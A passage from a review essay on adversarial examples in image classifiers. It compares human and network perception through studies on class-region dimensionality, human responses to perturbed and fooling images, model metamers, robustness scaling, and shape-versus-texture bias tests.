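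The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d of the directions, so each of these adds the full 1/6 to the expected squared distance. In the remaining d directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance outside the ellipsoid counts. If we treat the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R in those directions, we get

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

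For a wide ellipsoid, the second term is zero. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is then about 509, so the distance is about 22.6. With d = 3,060, the squared distance is 2 and the distance is about 1.4. An ordinary attack could cover a distance of 1.4, since changing every colour value by 8/255 moves an image by about 1.7.

However, the result depends heavily on the ellipsoid's width. With d = 3,060, the second term vanishes only if R is at least 22.6. If R is 1, the squared distance is about 468, nearly as large as for the wide 20-dimensional set. A high-dimensional set is therefore close to every image only if it is also wide in most of its dimensions, so the distances in real networks have to be measured.

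### Eighteen networks

The researchers measured these sets in 18 CIFAR-10 networks that ranged from no resistance to perturbations to over 70% accuracy under attack. As they predicted, more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets lay further from a random image. The squared distance was close to zero for the sets with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. Distances from photographs of other categories were slightly smaller but closely correlated with the distances from noise, which matters because real attacks start from photographs.

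Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. But some of their sampled images were recognisable. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced a visible horse, dog and deer, in categories with ratios of 140, 133 and 80, while one with 43% accuracy produced only noise.

These are only correlations, and the smaller sets could be a result of robustness rather than its cause, since adversarial training is designed to push the "cat" set away from photographs of dogs. Testing this would require reducing the dimension directly and seeing whether robustness improved.

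An earlier study with some of the same authors makes the causal explanation harder to accept. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started with a photograph from another category and changed it only along a limited number of random directions, searching for an image that the network would confidently assign to the target category. The fewer directions the search needs, the higher the dimension of the target set. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 directions were enough, which again puts the dimension above 3,000.

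This supports the finding of high dimension with a method that does not start from noise. But across the networks that Fort and colleagues compared, those with higher-dimensional sets were generally more accurate and *more* resistant to random noise and other common corruptions. The sets had more dimensions in networks trained on more photographs and fewer in networks trained on meaningless random labels. Random corruption differs from an optimised attack, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Still, high dimension can't simply be a measure of how badly a network has learned a category.

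### How much the starting point matters

In an informal post, one critic described repeating the sampling from a single-colour image instead of noise, which gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a neighbour-based estimate of about 13. The critic does not think these low figures are right either, but concludes that the method is extremely sensitive to the starting image, a choice the researchers had not justified.

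A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If the search moves each image only slightly before an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, the resulting sample will have about the same ratio. Starting from noise is still reasonable if the aim is to count images, since nearly all possible images look like noise. But the short distance the images moved is the informative result, and the figure of 3,060 adds little to it.

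The participation ratio also doesn't measure volume. A set of just 3,072 images, each black except for one colour value at full brightness, would score 3,071, because the images spread out equally in almost every direction. The critic makes the same point with sets shaped like thin tubes or scattered dust, which could come close to every image while filling almost none of the space. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that adversarial images must occupy very little volume, because otherwise a few tries with random noise would find one. A tiny share of all possible images can still be an astronomical number of images, but the dimension alone doesn't tell us how many.

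### What people would accept as a cat

The human side of the comparison is weaker because the researchers used the photographs in a dataset instead of asking people which images they would accept. People also recognise cats in line drawings, cartoons and silhouettes, which a collection of photographs is unlikely to cover.

People also accept many altered photographs as cats. If each of the 3,072 values in a cat photograph can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions, and people would call every one a cat. The set of images people accept therefore extends in all 3,072 dimensions, although it is extremely thin in most of them. Such faint noise would hardly affect the participation ratio, but strong noise around an object does. By adding noise that left the object recognisable, the critic raised both estimates for the human set to roughly 250, about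 the same as the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

If one fixed picture of a cat fills a quarter of a large image and random noise fills the rest, people would still say that the image shows a cat. The noise accounts for 112,896 of the 150,528 values, and these can vary freely. The participation ratio of this set of images would be about 112,896, not far below CLIP's 135,000. So the claim that human categories have about 20 dimensions and machine categories have thousands fails under a fair definition of the human category.

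People and networks still disagree about particular images. Every image in that set contains a cat, while the images sampled from ordinary networks contain nothing a person can recognise. No camera would produce these sampled images and the training data included nothing like them, so they are weak evidence of how a network classifies photographs. But they do show how its category generalises, which is part of what makes a concept humanlike. As with the panda, though, the network may have the human concept as well.

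### Counting and searching in other ways

For very small images, researchers can estimate the number of accepted images more directly. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that tell handwritten 1s from 0s in 28 by 28 pixel greyscale pictures. Its method samples pictures about equally often from every level of the network's output and estimates how many of the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures produce each level. People then rated samples from each level for how much they looked like a 1.

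One convolutional network was 97.9% accurate on ordinary test digits, but almost none of the images it confidently classified as a 1 looked like digits. Most just had a dark background. This supports the central claim without relying on dimensions. A different network, trained on digits with added noise, gave its highest scores mostly to images that did look like noisy 1s. So the strange images were avoidable, at least in this small task. Liu and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the networks they trained.

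The available answers also affect how networks compare with people. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, found that two networks limited to two categories gave most unrecognisable images very negative scores, which placed those images firmly in one category. A person could say that such an image shows neither. To follow Firestone's advice to equalise such constraints, researchers would have to give the network that option or take it away from the person.

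The search method also affects which accepted images turn up. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) searched for images that CLIP would match to a caption, building each image by adding up layers of different resolutions, from a single block of colour to full detail. They adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. This produced recognisable volcanic eruptions and winter scenes, whereas searching directly over pixels produced noise. The layers favour natural-looking images, which partly explains the result, but the information about what a volcano looks like had to come from CLIP. The images that CLIP matches to a caption therefore include pictures that people would accept as well as noise that they would not.

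### A wrong boundary with no observed errors

A simpler experiment shows how a network can pass an enormous test with the wrong rule. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres had the same centre, but one had radius 1 and the other radius 1.3. The correct rule is known exactly, so they could check what a network had learned.

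One network was simple enough to write its boundary as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the coordinates of a point after a rotation. The network is always right only if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. On a typical point the wrong coefficients averaged out and gave the right answer. An attacker can look for the rare points where they do not.

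Those rare points can be close to typical ones. A deeper network also made no errors on 10 million points from each sphere, but a search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that in this task *any* classifier with a small, fixed error rate must have errors near most points, and that the distance shrinks as dimensions are added. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the average distance is at most about 0.10.

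On this account, an image can lie close to an error without the network's category being strange, because any small amount of error would produce this closeness. But real images don't spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the theorem as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust classification of real images is impossible. Gilmer and colleagues also found that networks had room to improve. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the data, at an average distance of 6.59, whereas a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

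More data was enough to correct the simpler network's boundary. With 50 million training points instead of a million, all 500 of its coefficients fell within the correct range.

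## Testing people on images made to fool machines

The second step of the argument from adversarial images is that people label the altered photographs exactly as they label the originals. For years, most researchers checked this only by looking at the pictures. Zhou and Firestone pointed out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that very little work had tested it.

Asking people to label the altered pictures can miss small effects. A person would still label a photograph of a dog correctly even if a perturbation made the animal look slightly more like a cat to them, because the photograph contains so much other evidence for "dog". Experimenters therefore have to reduce the influence of that evidence, for which they can show the picture very briefly, offer only wrong answers, or ask people to compare two versions of it. They also need a control, because any added noise could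 make a picture harder to recognise.

### Small effects on people's choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise. The viewers had about two seconds to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, and added a layer in front of the networks to blur the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. The perturbation could change each colour value by up to 32 of its 255 steps. People could see the perturbation, but given enough time they generally still named the right object.

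As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped noise was the same in amount and kind but no longer lined up with the object, and it hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on the controls. A later paper that appears to use the same data reports that the error rate was on average 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the control.

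In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted animal more often than chance, which is hard to explain if the perturbations only made the pictures less clear.

The later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), also tested 50 people on pictures of cats and dogs without a time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that such large perturbations may simply cover parts of the animal that people need to see.

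They therefore ran three experiments with perturbations of 2 to 16 steps. Two versions of one photograph stayed on the screen until the person chose between them:

- 389 people saw a picture that the researchers had perturbed to look more like its true category to the networks, next to one perturbed to look less like it. They chose the better example of the category.
- 396 people saw a picture perturbed towards a wrong category, next to the same picture with the perturbation flipped left to right. They chose the one more like the wrong category.
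- 389 people saw a picture perturbed towards one wrong category, next to the same picture perturbed towards another. For example, they had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

The third experiment has the best control, because the researchers also asked about the other category. People's choices changed with the question, whereas if they had just preferred the cleaner picture, they would have chosen it both times. Across all sizes of perturbation, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment, and 5 to 7 points in the other two.

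So these perturbations affect people but don't fool them. People made few errors when classifying single pictures, even with perturbations of 16 steps. In the third experiment, with perturbations of 2 steps, they picked the predicted version 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time. Inattentive participants bring the human figure closer to 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues think this is a minor factor.

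The size of the overlap also depends on the network. A further 396 people compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches, with those from a self-attention network, which compares all parts of the image. They tended to find the self-attention version more like the target category (Cohen's d = 0.91, a large effect). The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly with the difference in edges. This suggests that people respond partly to faint changes in the outlines of things, which are less alien than a pattern with no visible meaning.

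### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone instead tested whether people can work out how a machine classified an image. Five of their eight experiments used nonsense patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects, such as a golden blob that it labels "bagel". The other three used perturbed digits, photographs and objects. The researchers recruited participants online, about 200 for each of seven experiments and 400 for the other. The images stayed on screen until people answered, and in most of the experiments the task was to guess which of the labels on offer was the machine's.

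They reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was between 81% and 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this does not measure how much people agree. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person chose the machine's label:

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
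|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, 8 to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
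| Photographs with noise in one corner, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The third row shows how much the two measures can differ. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. The chance of no matches is (47/48)⁴⁸, about 36.4%, and the chance of exactly one is about 37.2%. That leaves 26.4% with two or more, so the method would give 26.4 + 18.6 = 45% agreement if everyone guessed at random. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half of the images.

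Average agreement was still well above chance, so Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments to find out why. In the first, 200 people saw ten of the patterns with four labels each, so chance was 25%. When the other three labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked alternatives that shared some visible property with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, a network with 1,000 labels available labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano" with over 99% confidence, while people had to choose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

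How often people agreed with the network also depended on which images they saw. In the second experiment, the researchers first had people pick the most and least convincing of five patterns for each category. A new group of 100 people agreed with the network far more often than chance on the most convincing patterns, and another 100 agreed less often than chance on the least convincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both. In the third experiment, 198 people chose among ten labels. They agreed with the network on 26% of patterns made for networks that classify photographs, but were close to chance on patterns made for networks that read digits. The fourth experiment used new images that looked like static. People were at chance overall and did not reliably beat chance on any single image.

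The remaining experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. A group of 100 people again did better than chance when the alternatives were random, but another 100 did slightly worse than chance when the alternatives shared visible properties with the image. Two networks picked at random agreed on these images over 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

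Some of these tests were designed to be difficult for the similarity view. The researchers chose the competing labels because they seemed to fit the image, and a person could reasonably call the orange curve a lamp. But this also supports their main point, that people recognise a colour or curve that fits many categories, while the network treats the same pattern as nearly conclusive evidence for one. Zhou and Firestone can still reply that a classifier, unlike a person, cannot answer that something looks like a dog but isn't one. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, so their results were not meant to cover that case.

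### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The networks that produced the effects on people described so far all had mostly ordinary training. Adversarial training changes the result greatly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures to 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds without a noise mask, and participants then chose one of nine animal categories with no time limit. The researchers computed perturbations on an ordinary network and on adversarially trained versions of the same design.

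People nearly always gave the original category when the perturbations came from the ordinary network. When they came from an adversarially trained network, people chose a different category about 90% of the time at the largest perturbation size in the main comparison. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so hurried looking does not explain the effect.

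The perturbation had a norm of 30, meaning the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Two pictures from ImageNet, the large collection of photographs behind most of these networks, are typically about 130 apart, so the perturbation covers less than a quarter of the distance to another photograph. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers withstand random changes of up to the same norm. Blending in part of a real picture from the target category also failed to make people choose that category at this size. Getting people to choose the target more than 10% of the time took a norm of 47 with blending and 9 with the best network's perturbations.

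But a norm of 30 is large compared with the panda's perturbation. These pictures have 150,528 colour values, so spreading that norm evenly would change each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is roughly 20 brightness steps. Changing every value by one step gives a norm of only about 1.5. The experiment therefore does not show that perturbations as small as the panda's would fool people.

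It is also debatable whether people were fooled at all. If a perturbation changes a dog's face until viewers see a bird, "bird" may be a fair description of the new picture. The perturbation is then no longer adversarial by the definition used here, because people see a relevant difference. For the question of concepts, this matters less than the agreement between the network and people. Nobody gave the network information about which changes people would notice, but changes that made it more likely to label a picture a bird usually made people more likely to do so too. We would expect this if adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns and more on ones that people use.

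People needed about twice as large a perturbation as a second network of the same type to be disrupted by the same amount. The second network is a fairer comparison than the attacked one because the attacker doesn't use its gradient and can't read a brain's.

### Images that only the network recognises

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) seems to point the other way. Metamers are physically different things that a system treats as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. The researchers made metamers for a network much as Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt training pictures, but they started from random noise and matched the activity that a natural picture produced at a chosen stage of the network. They checked that this match was far closer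 than the match between two random pictures, and that the network gave the metamer and the original the same label.

Every later stage then also matches, because it receives the same input. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the new image as the same kind of thing.

In the first experiment, 22 people saw natural pictures and metamers from five networks, each image followed by a noise mask, and chose among 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy was close to chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Another 21 people did no better on metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. The problem also appeared in networks trained without labels, in networks trained to rely less on surface texture, and in networks that recognise speech. In the speech experiment, 20 listeners chose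 from 793 words, and their accuracy fell sharply for sounds matched at late stages.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less often than natural pictures.

These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues because the two experiments test different things. To resist perturbations, a network's category must include the images that people include, but it can also include images that people would reject. Suppose that a network labels as "cat" every image that people call a cat, and also a vast number of noise patterns. A small change to a cat photograph could not fool this network, because it would still label the photograph "cat" as long as people did. But a search that starts from noise could stop at one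 of the noise patterns and produce a metamer that no person recognises.

Feather and colleagues found that, among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of another network were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

The experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest, since both found that adversarial training brings images closer to what people can recognize. Gaziv and colleagues also started from noise, and people chose the target category 70% of the time, although the images for some categories were often unconvincing. When people have to choose among nine animals, an image can score highly as a bird even if nobody would call it one unprompted.

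Other networks also usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from ordinarily trained networks, and they tended to fail where people did. This suggests that much of the difference between a network and people here is specific to that network, so metamers are weak evidence that networks converge on a shared set of nonhuman concepts. The 20 images on which nearly all of ten networks agreed are better evidence, but Dujmović and colleagues selected them for agreement, so they show that such images exist, not that they are common.

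People might have private metamers too. An image that one person's visual system treats as a cat could look like noise to everyone else, and nobody can search a brain for such images the way they can search a network. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to the networks reduced the problem, so a recognition system does not have to have it. But this doesn't show that people are free of it. A later method, *MAME*, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, and may eventually help settle the question.

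### How robustness grows with scale

If adversarial training brings networks closer to people, more of it might close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this could go on CIFAR-10, where each colour value may change by up to 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results:

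L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E stays the same however large they become, so the loss can't fall below it. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

The best network correctly labelled 74% of pictures under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, up from the previous record of 71%. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The network that scored 74% used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many.

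They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled this network. From this small test, they estimate that people would also score about 90% on the full set, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. In one example, people stopped calling a horse a horse. If this estimate is right, about 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error come from labels that people would reject too, which leaves a gap of 16 points.

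That comparison still favours people, because the attacker used the network's gradient and had no equivalent for people. A perturbation designed for human vision might lower the 90%. On the other hand, the result applies only to small pictures and to one limit on the size of the change. A network trained to resist one kind of perturbation may not resist others.

The 74% was a record in 2024 and may have been beaten since. The most robust networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the study that measured how many dimensions a network's "cat" set has, scored in the same range, at over 70%. That study was not designed to set a record, so this is only weak evidence that progress has been slow. Still, these scores on altered versions of tiny photographs from ten categories are far below the near-perfect scores that networks reach on the originals.

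### Differences of degree and differences of kind

A difference in input explains part of the gap, since people cannot respond to a change that their screen does not display. It cannot explain why people ignored the ordinary network's perturbations at a norm of 30, because people can easily see a change averaging 20 brightness steps. Dujmović and colleagues make a similar point about nonsense patterns. People could partly interpret some patterns but not others, although the same procedure produced both, and there is no reason to think that it used invisible detail only in the patterns people could not interpret. They add that networks also fail on plainly visible changes to an object's colour or pose.

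The small biases in people's choices fit the idea that people and networks weigh the same cues differently. People respond to something in the networks' perturbations but give it very little weight. The results from adversarially trained networks also fit this idea, though less clearly, because these networks learned under different conditions from the start. We can't tell from people's answers whether adversarial training changed the weight of features that an ordinary network already has or made the network learn new ones.

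On images close to ordinary photographs, the difference between people and an adversarially trained network looks mostly like one of degree. People need about twice the perturbation to be fooled, and on CIFAR-10 they do perhaps 16 points better. Ordinary networks differ from people so much that it explains little to say they weight the same cues differently, since a cue that shifts human choices by two percentage points can determine a network's answer.

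On images very unlike photographs, the difference between networks and people is closer to one of kind than of degree. People see no cat in unrecognisable noise, so a network that classifies the noise as a cat is doing more than giving too much weight to a cue that people also use. Adversarial training reduces this difference but does not remove it. The best current description may be that an adversarially trained network's cat category includes most of what people would call a cat and much that they would not.

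## Images whose shape and texture disagree

In most perturbation experiments, people either could not see what had changed the network's answer or saw it only as noise. Cue-conflict images avoid this difficulty by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, as in a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin. People can usually see both the shape and the texture, so if they answer "cat" and a network answers "elephant", the network is responding to something they can also see.

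These images bear most directly on the possibility that a network has the human concept but gives other cues more weight. Freiesleben thought that a panda's shape ought to overrule a gibbon-like texture. Cue-conflict images test whether shape overrules texture in networks, and early results suggested that it mostly doesn't. Many later models give more humanlike answers, but critics have since argued that the test poorly measures how a network uses shape.

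### How researchers make and score the images

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made the images by style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another. It uses a network that can already recognise objects, and it separates two aspects of that network's activity. The "content" of a picture is how active each feature is at each position, which depends on where the edges and parts are. The "style" is how strongly each pair of features is active together, added up over the whole picture:

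Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ, summed over all positions k

Here Fᵢₖ is the activity of feature i at position k. Because the sum covers every position, G records which features occur together but not where. The procedure adjusts an image until its content matches that of a cat photograph and its G matches that of a photograph of elephant skin.

The standard set covers 16 everyday categories. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 pictures for shape and 48 for texture, and used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then saw a mask of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

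The score is called shape bias. If nₛ answers match the shape and nₜ match the texture, then

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A score of 100% means every counted answer followed the shape, and 0% means every one followed the texture.

### How the score rose

Adults scored about 96% for preferring shape over texture, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scored about 22%. Children aged four to six already average 88%, according to Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*.

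Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 81% on shape bias. It had the same design as the network trained on the original photographs, so that network's low score was not a necessary result of the design.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that one cause of texture bias is the way training pictures are cropped. Researchers usually alter training pictures at random to get more use out of them (data augmentation), often by cutting out a small part of the picture and enlarging it. A tight crop of a cat may show little except fur, so the network has to learn to call fur "cat". When Hermann and colleagues used gentler crops and added blur, noise and colour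 changes, their networks classified most cue-conflict images by shape. Because texture bias depends so much on how the training pictures are altered, it is weak evidence of a deep difference between minds and machines.

Geirhos and others found in 2021 that the best networks had become about as accurate as people on many kinds of distorted picture, but the networks and people still tended to get different pictures wrong. So matching people's accuracy, or their shape bias, doesn't show that a network recognises things in the same way they do.

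The scores kept rising with larger models. Google's ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion adjustable weights, reportedly scored 87% in 2023. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had the generator remove it under each of several captions, and chose the caption that helped most. With Google's generator Imagen, this method scored 99%, slightly higher than people. The noise may be part of the reason, since noise destroys fine texture before outlines.

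Training with language also seems to move networks towards shape. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested a version of CLIP at successive stages of training. Its preference for texture was strongest early on and then declined, which made it more humanlike. Over the same period, however, its similarity judgments became less like people's ratings of how badly distortion had damaged a picture. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, also report a shift towards shape in small networks trained with guidance from a frozen language model.

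### Prompts and the order of words

A vision-language model takes a question along with the picture, so researchers can change the question without changing the model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues moved one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt. None of the models they tested reached the human shape bias of 96%.

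A prompt does not change the model's weights, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of these shapes, even when it answered with the texture. At least part of its low score was therefore due to reporting the texture instead of a shape it could recognise.

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, found a similar flexibility with new categories. They showed versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude photographs of toy blocks and gave the blocks invented names. For example, if a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", what is a yellow cube? The models tended to go by shape rather than colour. This tendency was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions, although two of the three models showed the reverse when choosing the odd one out.

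In the written version, the models relied more on shape when the description mentioned shape first ("shape cube and color red") than when it gave the same facts with the colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat whatever a speaker mentions first as more important, which would be a reasonable inference about language. If so, a shape preference measured with one wording would not be a fixed property of the model's concept.

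### What the ratio leaves out

The formula for shape bias discards every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose that two models each classify 1,000 cue-conflict images:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 150 | 250 | 80% |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 900 | 80% |

Model A recognises the shape in most of the images. Model B recognises almost nothing, but the two have the same score.

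A model's shape bias can also rise without the model learning anything new about shape. A model that gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers has a shape bias of 25%. If a change to the model cuts the texture answers to 50 and leaves the shape answers at 200, its shape bias becomes 80%.

Something like this seems to happen when engineers compress networks by storing their weights with fewer bits. Kim and colleagues tested ResNets at precisions from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. A separate measure of how well the networks used each cue showed that they were getting worse at using both shape and texture.

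The result also depends on which answers the researcher permits. Suppose an image combines a cat's shape with a dog's texture, and a network's best guess is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and then "dog". A researcher who considers only "cat" and "dog" will credit the network with recognising the cat's shape, although its best guess was "rabbit".

The set of allowed labels has a large effect on measured shape bias. When Kim and colleagues allowed ImageNet-trained convolutional networks to use all their labels, the networks gave the shape's label on an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture's on 21%. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% (4/25) with all labels and 40% (20/50) with the restricted set. Even 40% is far below the human score, so the early finding of a difference between humans and networks still holds,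 but small differences between models may mean very little.

### What the pictures contain

The images themselves also have problems. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the supposed texture often includes colours and pieces of outline. For example, when style transfer gives a boat a "chair texture", bits of chair remain visible, so a network that labels the image "chair" may be recognising part of a chair's shape.

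Style transfer also paints the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the object's shape appears only once. This favours texture in a convolutional network, which adds up evidence from all over the image. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background but kept it on the object. The networks' shape bias rose substantially, and for ordinary networks the increase was about as large as that from training on stylised pictures. Since the networks themselves had not changed, much of their apparent texture bias came from the area around the object.

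The icons people clicked on were silhouettes of the 16 categories. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this encouraged people to match outlines, especially when they were unsure. That is plausible, but seems unlikely to explain much of their 96% score.

People also find many of the pictures hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures. In some images, though, the texture hid the shape, as when elephant skin covered a keyboard. If people often can't identify the texture, they prefer shape partly because it is the cue they can identify.

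### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They argue that a network may pick a cue in a conflict because it stands out, even if the network doesn't depend on it in ordinary pictures. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 squares and shuffled them.
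- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a grid of 6 by 6.
- To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

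| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling small squares leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy after shuffling, but only a fifth when the filter reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts, and that calling them texture-biased is a mistake.

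The comparison is uneven because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' own measurements, a filter of this kind left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling the squares of a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have reduced performance more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations don't fully remove a cue and can add artefacts.

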